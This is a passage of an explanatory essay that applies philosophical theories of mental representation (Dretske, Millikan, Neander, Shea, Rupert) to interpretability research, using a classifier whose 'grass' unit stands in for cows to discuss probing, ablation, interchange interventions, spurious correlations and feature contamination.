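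Millikan accepts the result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see the sunrise. The result seems harder to defend if we want to predict behaviour. We can predict what the kimu will do when someone plants the flag by taking its state to be about red, and what the unit will do with a camel on grass by taking its activation to be about grass. Taking the activation to be about cows is more useful for explaining why training connected the unit to the answer, and why that answer is wrong for the camel.

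Millikan's theory may also make contents too specific. Snapping at an infected fly didn't help any frog, so perhaps the frog's state means "food that is not infected". Labels raise a similar worry for a trained network, because the answer "cow" reduced the loss when the picture's label was "cow", whatever the picture showed. If the annotators also labeled plywood cows as "cow", the unit's content might be "something an annotator would call a cow". Millikan excludes background conditions such as gravity because they don't vary with the signal, but labels do.

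Karen Neander looks instead at what causes the signal. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected for responding to, and a system can respond only to what affects it. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for responding to it, and the content is "something small, dark and moving". Similarly, the grass unit isn't sensitive to cows, so its content is "grass".

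Neander also has a way to rule out the pixels as what the unit represents. Selection favoured the frog's response to patterns of light because it was a means of responding to prey, not the other way round. If the same holds for training, the grass unit represents grass, not the pixel patterns through which it detects grass.

One concern is that Neander's theory leaves little room for error, since it counts a frog that snaps at a pellet as correct. Neander replies that a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and that this is misrepresentation. Similarly, the grass unit would be in error if a corrupted connection made it fire at sand. But if the unit had learned to respond to green textures in general, its content would be "green texture", and firing at a green carpet would be correct. Neander's theory keeps content close to what the unit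 responds to, which is what a researcher looking for a confound wants to know.

Nicholas Shea's theory gives evolution a smaller role than classical teleosemantics does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains this with Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a human being. The duplicate has no history of selection, so on classical teleosemantics its brain states have no content. Shea accepts that they have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as the duplicate learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour. The relevant functions, which he calls task functions, can therefore come from learning or design.

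Shea holds that what a state represents depends on which of its correlations directly explains the system's success at its task. If the task is to sort cows from camels, the grass unit's correlation with cows explains the success directly, and its correlation with grass explains it only because grass and cows tend to appear together, which favours the view that the unit represents cows. But in a larger network, later units might combine the grass signal with signals for legs, horns and humps before the network gives an answer. The correlation with grass might then explain this unit's contribution. So to apply Shea's theory, we need to know how the rest of the network uses the unit.

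### The strongest statistical link

Some philosophers have tried to identify what a state is about without appealing to functions, by choosing the candidate with the strongest statistical link to the state. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) applies this idea to mental terms for natural kinds, such as biological species. On his theory, a term refers to the kind whose members most reliably cause it when the thinker encounters them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term occurs at four of six encounters with one kind, all three with a second, and one of four with a third. The term therefore refers to the second kind, and five of its eight occurrences are errors.

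Rupert thus allows for error, and he avoids disjunctions because "dog or fox" is not a natural kind. But the result depends on the direction in which we measure the link. If we measure how likely each kind is to be present given that the term has occurred, the first kind is the most likely, with four cases out of eight against three.

The grass unit fires on every picture of grass in the second dataset and on 95% of the pictures of cows, so on Rupert's measure it represents grass. On the first dataset, it fires on 100% of both, so the theory doesn't determine which one it represents.

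Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories of this sort don't fully solve the problem of error. Suppose a unit fires at 90% of the cows it encounters, then encounters three yaks and fires at all of them. On Rupert's measure, its content becomes "yak", and thousands of firings at cows become errors.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories pick out the wrong point in the causal chain as a state's content. A unit's link with the pixel patterns that make it fire is at least as strong as its link with anything in the world. Rupert's theory may be able to exclude these patterns because it restricts content to natural kinds, but theories without that restriction can't.

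According to Artiga and Sebastián, these theories also have trouble when one state has two contents or two states share the same content. The first problem matters for neural networks because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron fires for 90% of cows and 89% of traffic lights, a rule that counts only the strongest link leaves out the traffic lights. Finally, they object that these theories don't explain why a state has any content at all. One could also look for the strongest correlate of the coin's diameter, but finding it would not show that the coin represents anything.

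### What training leaves undetermined

The table shows how each theory applies to a grass unit that a classifier has learned to use for the answer "cow". The last column is for a classifier trained on the second dataset.

| Theory | Content after training on the first dataset | Content after training on the second dataset | Firing at a camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's learning period, with the "water" test | Grass | Grass | Correct |
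| Dretske's indicator functions | Grass or cow | Grass | Correct |
| Asymmetric dependence | Grass, or a pixel pattern | Grass, or a pixel pattern | Correct |
| Millikan | Cow | Cow | Error |
| Neander | Grass | Grass | Correct |
| Shea | Probably cow | Probably cow | Probably an error |
| Best Test Theory | Undetermined | Grass | Correct |

One reason the content can be undetermined is that the candidates always occur together. Fodor argued that if all small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat were flies, and all flies were such things, selection could not have favoured detecting one over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping also occur together, but only the pumping helped to preserve hearts. If two properties have different effects, only one of them may explain why a trait survived.

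This reply doesn't determine what the frog represents, because both candidate contents played a causal role in selection. Ancestral frogs survived because they responded to small, dark, moving things and because this fed them. The same is true of the grass unit. It responded to grass, and its firing raised the probability of the answer "cow", which matched the label because there was a cow. Training strengthened the connection because of this whole sequence. Millikan takes the content from the end of the sequence, and Neander takes it from the beginning. Nicholas Agar combines the two and says that the frog represents "small, dark, moving food". By the same reasoning, the grass unit would represent "grass with a cow on it", and it would be wrong about the camel.

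Exceptions in the data help only when the problem is that the candidates always occur together. The 50 exceptions in the second dataset show that the unit responds to grass, but grass and cows both still help explain why training kept it. More photographs can't settle whether Millikan or Neander is right, and philosophers haven't settled it either. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this indeterminacy as an objection that has led many to suspect that the whole project is doomed. Researchers don't have to wait for an answer to report that a unit responds to grass and that the classifier uses it as a sign of cows, which is more informative than saying that it "represents" either.

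### Applications to trained networks

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, large networks of different kinds come to represent the world in similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence comes from alignment measures, which assess how far pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. Landau and Keren object that such measures can't show why a state has one content and not another, or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

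For example, if one network contained only the grass unit and another only the cow-shape unit, the networks would be perfectly aligned on the first dataset, because every pair of pictures would get the same values in both.

Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. After they corrected for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, although some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren recommend that researchers instead ask what an activation contributes to a particular task and which later parts of the network use it. They think Shea's theory allows trained networks to have representations even though the networks did not evolve.

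Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that learned functions can explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Wu accepts that activations encode statistical regularities, but argues that a representation in the relevant sense must also stand for something, that later processing must be sensitive to what it stands for, and that the system's own organisation must distinguish correct from incorrect. Wu argues that Dretske's learning period presupposes a system with the right causal and functional organisation, and finds the same pattern in teleosemantics and several other theories.

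After training, our classifier seems to fail the last of these requirements, because only an observer notices the mistake when the grass unit fires at a camel. During training, the mistake does raise the loss, but only because somebody supplied a label. Still, the requirement may be too strict, since a frog that swallows a pellet may never register its mistake either. Wu also treats what determines a state's content as a separate question, so the argument doesn't favour "cow" or "grass", and if it is correct, the unit may represent neither.

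Many language models have been trained only on text, which raises the further question of whether their activations can represent the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines findings in which relations among activations mirror relations in the world. In one of them, activity along certain directions follows the order of historical events. Williams argues that, because such correspondences are easy to find, one grounds representational content only if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. This condition is related to Harding's criteria for representation.

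Williams gives two other explanations for such a finding. The correspondence could be a coincidence, or the activations could correspond to some other structure that resembles the one in the world and more directly explains what the model does. For example, texts about events of the same period may use similar words. A model that had learned only which words occur together might then place the events roughly in date order, much as the grass unit separates cows from camels.

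## How can one test whether the network uses the information?

Several of these theories require a system to use the information in an internal state. In 2003 the philosopher William Ramsey objected that a state may respond reliably to something and affect behaviour without informing the rest of the system of anything. *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors* (Salay, 2011) sets out Ramsey's argument against Dretske and extends it.

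Ramsey accepts that selection connected the magnetosomes of marine bacteria to the flagella that propel them because the magnetosomes respond reliably to the right conditions. But he asks for a further reason to think that the information they carry played any part in this. On his view, saying that one thing carries information about another only means that somebody could use the first to learn about the second. In Salay's illustration, salt starts to dissolve when a drop of water falls on it. Somebody could infer from the salt that a liquid is present, but the salt dissolves whether or not anybody does. Ramsey concludes that the magnetosomes affect the flagella as links in a causal chain, not by informing them of anything. The same seems true of our classifier, which multiplies the grass unit's value by the strength of a connection whether or not we call the unit a detector.

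Salay argues that no better theory of information could help, because whether something is a detector depends on its role in a larger system. A magnetised rod attracts metal, but it is a metal detector only where something uses it to find metal. Anyone who calls a neuron a detector must therefore explain how the larger system uses the neuron's information. But a system that can use information, she says, can already represent things, which is the ability the detectors were supposed to explain. She compares the mistake to pointing at a car's engine and saying that the acceleration happens there.

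The usual reply is that downstream use distinguishes a representation from a mere link in a chain. To avoid Salay's circle, the reply needs a definition of use that doesn't assume the rest of the system understands anything. Yetman (2025) offers one in *Representation in large language models*. Yetman grants that information is not a substance and plays no causal role, but says a system exploits the information in a state when its behaviour depends on that state in a way that fits the state's content. For example, someone can use a map of Toronto to navigate or to soak up spilled milk. Redrawing a street on the map would change the navigator's route but not how well the map absorbs milk.

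This definition mentions only what would happen if somebody altered the state, so it seems to avoid the circularity. It doesn't fully answer Ramsey's objection, because altering any link in a causal chain changes what follows, often in a predictable way. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, without mentioning representations. He argues that such an account would be hard for people to follow and would miss generalisations. If that is why we speak of representations, a claim such as "this unit represents cows" is justified only if it helps us predict what happens when somebody changes the unit.

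### Three criteria and their tests

Harding turns this idea into experiments on language models. For Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property Z if it carries information about Z, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent Z. These conditions come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding treats them as parts of a theory rather than a complete definition.

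To test for information, a researcher trains a probe for Z and checks that its average loss on new examples is below some threshold.

To test for use, the researcher removes the information about Z from an activation vector h, leaves everything else in it unchanged, and sees whether the system does worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the vector. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let G be the set of probes that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do, for instance because they are linear and no larger than necessary. An intervention a, which replaces h with a(h), reduces the information about Z if

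H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g for Z in G.

Every such probe must become less certain about Z. To leave another property Y alone, the intervention must satisfy

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every successful probe g_Y for Y,

so that the predictions about Y hardly change. Harding calls this the control condition, and an ablation of Z has to meet it for every property other than Z.

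The system uses the information about Z on a given input if an ablation makes its output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99% and "are" at 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switched to "was" with 99% and "were" with 1%, its output might also be worse, but this would not show that it had used the information about number.

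To test for misrepresentation, the researcher looks at an error and moves the activation towards the correct value. If p is the true distribution over the labels, the intervention must satisfy

KL(p ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h)) for every successful probe g for Z in G,

and it must again leave other properties alone. If the output then improves in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented Z. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher alters an activation until the probes for parts of speech move towards "noun". If the suspicion is right about that activation, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence's being grammatical.

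### The grass unit passes for "cow"

Suppose a classifier reads only the grass unit. We train it on the second dataset, where 95% of the animals on grass are cows. It learns to give "cow" a probability of 0.95 when the unit fires and 0.05 when it doesn't. The best linear probe for "cow" on this unit gives the same probabilities.

We take a picture of a cow on grass and set the unit halfway between its two values. The probe's probability for "cow" drops from 0.95 to 0.5, so the entropy of its prediction rises from about 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The classifier's own probability for "cow" also drops to 0.5, as we would expect if it had been using information about cows.

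Next we take an image of a camel on grass, which the classifier labels a cow, and switch the unit off. The classifier's probability for "camel" rises from 0.05 to 0.95. The unit therefore appears to carry information about cows that the classifier uses, and to misrepresent this camel as a cow.

The unit passes the test equally well if we label it "grass". A probe for grass might give a probability of 0.99 when the unit fires, and setting the unit halfway would reduce this to 0.5. The classifier's answer gets worse by the same amount because the intervention is the same. The experiment shows that the classifier depends on this unit, but not which of the two labels describes the information it gets from the unit.

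The control condition reveals the problem only if somebody trains a probe for grass; otherwise, the unit passes every test for "cow". Ablating "cow" should leave the grass probe's predictions almost unchanged, but here they shift by about 0.92 bits. The intervention is therefore not strictly an ablation of "cow", and no better one is possible, since a single number carries both pieces of information. Harding allows that in such cases it may be genuinely indeterminate which of the correlated properties the activations represent. Since probes are easy to train, Harding recommends controlling for many properties, including ones suggested by experts or by the model itself.

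Correcting the camel error by switching the unit off doesn't settle what the unit represents either. If the unit is about grass, it fired accurately, and switching it off made it wrong about the grass while correcting the answer about the animal. Harding notes that theorists who follow Neander usually deny that an uncooperative environment causes misrepresentation. They could say that the unit correctly represented the grass and that the classifier wrongly treated grass as a sign of cows. Switching the unit off would repair the answer whether the unit had misrepresented the camel as a cow or correctly represented the grass.

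### Should misrepresentation be a criterion?

Yetman argues that we shouldn't need a test for misrepresentation to count something as a representation, because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only highways can succeed with a map that is wrong about everything else. Like the Toronto map, the grass unit may be accurate but misused by the network.

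Chalmers instead seems to see the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition of adequacy on a theory of content, more than as a principle that determines what a state represents. If a theory implied that no state could ever be in error, that would count against the theory. This seems the better way to use the requirement, because to correct an activation, one first has to decide which property it should be correct about. We therefore can't use the correction to determine whether the unit's content is "cow" or "grass".

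Chalmers thinks that most theories base a state's content on information, use or both. Under a principle of information, the content depends on what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions. Under a principle of use, it depends on the processing and behaviour that the state drives. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate.

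Among interpretability methods, probing relies on the information principle, with interventions as an additional check, while causal tracing relies almost entirely on the use principle. Causal tracing restores activations in a disrupted network to see which of them bring back the original answer. Chalmers describes how researchers used it to find a layer that seemed to matter for a language model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then retrained this layer to produce "Rome". The model then recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". An intervention can therefore have some, but not all, of the effects we would expect if the representation had the proposed content.

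### How much behaviour has to change

Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state R of a system S to represent z:

- R carries information about z.
- S can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind this behaviour.

"Robustly" means that the behaviour would persist if circumstances changed slightly. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks. Similarly, a map of Toronto should help its owner get between any two points in the city, not only from the station to one shopping centre.

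One of Yetman's examples is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or rules. Nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. When they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98% of its predictions on a standard test were still legal. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe could read from the activations whether each square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output for a square switched from one player to the other, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

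This is stronger evidence than a change from "cow" to "camel", because changing the owner of one square makes particular moves legal and others illegal. An activation that followed some loose correlate of the board would be unlikely to produce the right changes. Our classifier has only two answers, so almost any signal that influences them will appear to do so in the expected way.

Whether the grass unit represents cows also depends on what counts as "robust". On farms like those in the second dataset, the classifier keeps working when the light or the camera changes, but it fails when camels stand on grass. Yetman discusses similar cases in which a language model relies on a rule of thumb, and accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and environment being explained. By this standard, the unit could represent cows on a farm but not in Mongolia. The choice of environment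 raises the same difficulty as Dretske's choice of channel conditions.

Yetman also warns against concluding too much from an intervention that changes nothing. If a grease fire and a lightning strike are each enough to burn a house down, preventing only one of them won't save it. Similarly, a classifier might answer "cow" whenever either the grass unit or the cow-shape unit fires. For a picture of a cow on grass, switching off either unit alone would leave the answer unchanged, so each would seem unused, but switching off both would change it. Researchers can detect such redundancy by rerunning the network on the same picture with different units switched off, if they test the right combinations.

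### Specificity and invariance

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask what a neuron represents. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of evidence. A response is sensitive to a property if one can infer the property from the response. It is specific if the property accounts for most of its variation. It is invariant to another property if that property makes no further difference to the response once the first is fixed. It is functional if the brain uses the information downstream.

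Their example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. If the experimenters use a species whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones don't, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. If they use a species whose apples can be ripe while still green, they can check whether the person still distinguishes ripe green apples from unripe green ones.

Pohl and colleagues require causal evidence for functionality. Activity might spill over from the neurons that represent ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. Activity there would correlate with both the apple's ripeness and the person's choice, but stimulating the area would not affect the choice. In a well-known 1990 experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports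 of the motion they saw shifted towards that direction.

The other kinds of evidence have measures based on mutual information. In the table, C is the animal, B is the background and U is the unit's activation. (The units have a trace of random noise that is unrelated to the picture, because otherwise the formula for invariance can require dividing zero by zero.)

| Measure | Formula | Grass unit, second dataset | Cow-shape unit, second dataset | Either unit, first dataset |
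|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the animal | I(C;U) / H(C) | about 0.71 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Specificity to the animal | I(C;U) / H(U) | about 0.71 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Invariance to the background | 1 − I(B;U\|C) / H(U\|C) | about 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to the animal, background fixed | I(C;U\|B) / H(C\|B) | 0 | about 1 | undefined |

Sensitivity and functionality can't rule out a confound, because the grass unit has both. Its activation varies with the animal, and the classifier's answer depends on it. Specificity suggests a problem, since the animal leaves about 29% of the unit's variation on the second dataset unexplained. Noise could also cause this, but the low invariance shows that nearly all of the remaining variation follows the background. When we hold the background fixed, the unit is no longer sensitive to the animal.

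Sensitivity and specificity have the same values here only because the animal and the units each have an entropy of about 1 bit. Suppose instead that a unit has a different value for each of the four combinations of animal and background, and that all four are equally common. One can then infer the animal perfectly from the unit, so the sensitivity is 1, but the animal accounts for only half of the unit's variation. The unit's invariance to the background is 0, but its sensitivity to the animal with the background fixed is still 1, so it carries information about the animal that doesn't come from the background. A unit with low invariance may thus respond to both properties, and one needs the last measure in the table to tell whether it does.

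These measures also clarify what a network's later layers contribute. Processing can't increase sensitivity, but Pohl and colleagues point out that specificity and invariance tend to increase along the stages of visual processing. For instance, populations of neurons in a later visual area respond mainly to the kind of object and not to its orientation.

On the first dataset, even the grass unit scores 1 for invariance to the background. The score measures whether changing the background affects the unit when the animal stays the same, and in these photographs the background never varies unless the animal does. A perfect score can therefore mean that nobody has tested the unit's invariance. On real data, a researcher should report both the invariance score and how often the suspected confound varied independently of the concept.

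Pohl and colleagues also warn that a constrained experiment may hide dependencies that exist in natural surroundings or create ones that don't.

### How researchers intervene on a direction

In a real network, the information is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers alter activations along directions in activation space. Harding discusses one such method, iterative null space projection, which trains a linear probe to predict the property and removes from every activation vector the part that the probe uses. It then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats this until no linear probe can predict the property. A non-linear probe may still recover it. The method can also remove information about other properties, because it makes the probes' predictions as uncertain as possible, which is more than Harding's definition of an ablation requires.

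To check that the damage isn't just from removing so many directions, Elazar and colleagues compared the method with removing the same number of random directions. This control is useful, but it doesn't rule out a confound. If a classifier relies on grass, removing the grass direction will hurt its performance more than removing a random one.

Another method adjusts the activation in small steps to lower the probe's loss for a chosen label. Harding proposes adding a penalty for any change in the predictions of probes for other properties. With enough exceptions in the data, this penalty could help to separate "cow" from "grass". It can't do so on the first dataset, because the two concepts have the same labels and therefore the same probe. The method would try to change that probe's prediction while penalising any change in it.

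### Interventions with pictures where cow and grass disagree

Harding also mentions that researchers can address correlated properties by intervening only on inputs that have one property without the other. This works best with an interchange intervention, in which the researcher replaces an activation on one input with the activation from another.

Suppose the classifier uses both the grass unit g and the cow-shape unit s, and gives "cow" the probability σ(2.94g + 2.94s − 2.94). This is 0.95 for a cow on grass, 0.05 for a camel on sand, and 0.5 for a cow on sand or a camel on grass. We start with a picture of a cow on grass and replace one activation with its value from another picture. In the last column, we replace the reading along the direction that a linear probe would find on the first dataset. This probe weights the two units equally, so its reading is proportional to g + s.

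| Picture that supplies the new value | Probability of "cow" after replacing the grass unit | After replacing the cow-shape unit | After replacing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Camel on grass | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cow on sand | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The first dataset allows only the experiment in the top row, where the two units give the same result, so intervening on them is no more informative than correlating them with the labels. A picture of a camel on grass separates them, because it differs from the original in the animal but not the background. Replacing the grass unit's value with its value from this picture leaves the answer unchanged, while doing the same for the cow-shape unit reduces the probability to 0.5. With a cow on sand, the results are reversed. The probe's direction responds to both replacements, so it mixes the two signals,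 although on the first dataset it would have looked like a perfect cow direction.

Showing the network pictures of camels on grass would reveal, without any intervention, that the grass unit responds to grass. It would not reveal whether the classifier relies on the unit, since the unit may have no effect on the classifier's answers. Intervening on the unit while the network processes ordinary pictures would show that the classifier relies on it, but not what the unit responds to. A researcher who does both can find out that the classifier relies on grass when it answers "cow".

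Such an experiment needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one property. Harding points out that these are easy to find in simple linguistic settings, such as sentences that differ in the gender of a pronoun, but much harder to construct in general. We also have to assume that the network represents the second input correctly and that the two activations represent everything else in the same way. If all our cows are black and white and all our camels are brown, replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass also changes the animal's colour. A unit that responded only to black-and-white hides would then give the same results as the cow-shape unit in every row of the table.

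## Why do networks learn from spurious sources, and what do image models show?

If all the cows in the training pictures are black and white and all the camels are brown, a network may learn to detect hide color instead of cows, because the usual training procedure does nothing to prevent it from relying on a confound.

### What the loss leaves open

The training loss depends only on the network's answers and the labels. In the first dataset, with 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, the grass unit g and the cow-shape unit s always have the same value. A classifier that gives "cow" the probability σ(a·g + b·s − 3) therefore has the same predictions and loss on this dataset whenever a + b is the same. If a is 6 and b is 0, it uses only the background, and if a is 0 and b is 6, it uses only the animal's shape. For a cow on sand, which the dataset doesn't contain, the first classifier gives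 "cow" a probability of 0.05 and the second gives 0.95.

Rare exceptions make only a small difference to the loss. On the second dataset, with its 50 exceptions, a classifier that relies on grass alone has an average loss of about 0.29 bits per picture, while one that uses the cow's shape can get close to zero. If only one of the 500 camels stands on grass, the best loss with grass alone is about 0.01 bits, so learning the shape would reduce the loss very little.

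### Which of two equal predictors a classifier follows

When the loss doesn't determine which property a classifier uses, the course of training determines it. Suppose each unit takes the value 1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't, so we can drop the constant, and both connections start at zero. Tripling the grass unit's values makes grass change the activations more without making it more predictive. Gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the activation that passes through it, so the grass unit's connection grows three times as fast as the cow-shape unit's. Its activation is also three times as large, so grass contributes nine times as much to the answer as cow shape does. By the time the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for a cow on grass, it gives only 0.09 for a cow on sand.

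Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, tested whether one can predict which of two perfectly correlated properties a classifier will use. In one, the classifier learned to distinguish Spanish passages containing computer code from English prose. When it was then tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, it classified them by language rather than by whether they contained code.

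The experiments covered 37 properties of text, from passive voice to sycophancy. They tested 663 pairs of these properties, with the correlation in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. Other language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the intended combination of properties. Some of the classifiers were linear probes on the model's activations, and others were copies of the model with weights changed by fine-tuning.

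The outcome of a contest between properties A and B is d(A,B), the average log-odds by which the classifier favours A over B on the two combinations left out of training. The analysis gave each property a strength S, chosen so that, as nearly as possible,

d(A,B) = S(A) − S(B).

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. If language beat code by 4 and code beat hedging by 3, language should beat hedging by 7. Strengths calculated without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

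For probes, a property's strength closely followed how much it changed the average activations, much as in our example with the enlarged grass unit. Language was among the strongest properties, since it affects every word of a passage. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a probe trained for one of them can easily detect a different property that accompanies it in the training data.

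However, a property's strength can depend on the method and the prompt. The strengths for probes and for fine-tuning were only weakly correlated, and naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned classifiers towards it but had little effect on the probes. A single number per property also can't explain some of the results. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the confident passages were happy and the hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. The results are preliminary. People designed the experiments, but AI tools did much of the coding, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

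### Properties unrelated to the label

One might expect a network to ignore the background once it no longer predicts the answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that this can fail. In their model, an input is a sum of many directions at right angles to one another:

x = Σ_core y·z_j·m_j + Σ_background z_j·m_j.

Here, m_j is a direction, z_j is the amount of it in the input, and the label y is 1 or −1. In training, each z_j lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the label. Only the core directions change sign with the label, so they predict it perfectly and the background directions are useless for prediction.

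The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Early in training, many of the neurons come to fire almost only for one of the two classes. This asymmetry is what lets the background in. For a neuron that fires mostly for cows, each training step changes its weight on a background direction in proportion to the average of

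(1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) × (1 if the neuron fires, 0 if not) × z_j.

Suppose half the pictures show cows, the average amount of grass is 0.5 for both animals, and the neuron fires for every cow and one camel in ten, regardless of the grass. The cows contribute 0.25 to the average and the camels −0.025, so the weight on grass grows. In a linear network, where every neuron responds to every picture, the camels would contribute −0.25 and cancel the cows. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks avoid this problem.

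The contamination does no harm as long as the background stays as it was in training. When the background amounts become negative in the test data, they lower the neuron's weighted sum, and if the sum falls below zero, the neuron stops responding to the cow. The network's error is therefore close to zero on the training distribution but remains large on the shifted one.

Such a neuron does respond to cows, so grass is not the spurious source of its correlation with them. But its activation also depends on the background. Balancing the backgrounds, as in the third dataset, removes the correlation between grass and cows, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce a neuron that responds only to cows.

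The proof covers a simple network, and the evidence from larger ones is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added red pixels around the small photographs of a standard dataset and trained a network on the result. Pictures of what its features responded to differed clearly in colour from those for a network trained on the original photographs. A spurious correlation cannot easily explain this, because the red pixels were unrelated to the labels. But this is a visual comparison, which does not measure how much the features changed.

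In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the activations of CLIP, a large image model that copes well with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The copies were about as accurate as CLIP on the familiar kind of picture. On unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies closed only about half the accuracy gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this, since any correlations present in CLIP's activations should affect the original and the copy alike. This argument isn't conclusive, because if grass accompanies cows in the pictures used for copying, it also predicts CLIP's response to cows, and a copy could learn to reproduce that response by detecting grass.

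### Probes that never saw the concept

The same mechanisms apply to probes that researchers train on a finished network. *Probing the Probes* examined 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Each probe learned from 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. A picture yields far more activation values than there were training pictures, so every probe could classify its training pictures perfectly, and so could many other directions.

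The researchers built deliberately misaligned concept activation vectors (CAVs), the directions that linear probes find, to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from confounds. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe and ran it on pictures without horses until they had 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other pictures without horses. None of its training pictures contained a horse, so it could learn only what accompanies or resembles horses.

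On pictures with and without the real concept, these misaligned probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the misaligned probes had about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

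The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any example of the concept, so an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a probe has found the concept. It does not show that three quarters of an ordinary probe's success comes from confounds. The ordinary probe selected the false positives, so the procedure itself creates some overlap between the two directions. Two probes can also get the same pictures right by using different information.

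The ordinary directions are still of some use. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the probability of a given dog breed about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes. For cars, subtracting the component that the ordinary direction shares with the misaligned one made roads and vegetation less prominent in synthetic images designed to match the direction. But this subtraction also removes any information about cars that the two directions share.

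### Where a probe's reading comes from

*Probing the Probes* also traced each reading to places in the picture. The layer's activations form a grid, with many channels at each position, and a linear probe adds up contributions from all of them. The contribution of position (h,w) is

φ(h,w) = b/(HW) + Σ_c v(c,h,w)·z(c,h,w),

where z is the activation, v is the probe's weight, c runs over the channels, b is the probe's constant, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. These contributions add up exactly to the probe's total score. Laid over the photograph, they show which regions raise it.

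For cars, the maps often highlighted the wheels and the road beneath them. For buildings, they frequently highlighted the upper corners of the picture, a pattern that other visualisation methods didn't readily reveal. The researchers suspect that the probe was detecting sky, which would indicate an outdoor photograph, but they note that a sky detector should highlight the whole sky and not just one spot. The corners may matter because image networks pad the borders of a picture, which can give them information about absolute position. The maps show that the probe relied on the corners, but whether it was detecting sky remains uncertain.

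Probes that gave each channel the same weight at every position were much less likely to use the corners. This constraint, called spatial pooling, also leaves far fewer weights to learn.

### Training on outlined objects

One way to reduce a probe's reliance on the background is to train it so that its contribution map matches the object's outline. The researchers trained some probes this way, then tested all the probes on ordinary pictures and on pictures with the original background replaced by a random one. They also measured the share of positive contributions that fell inside the object.

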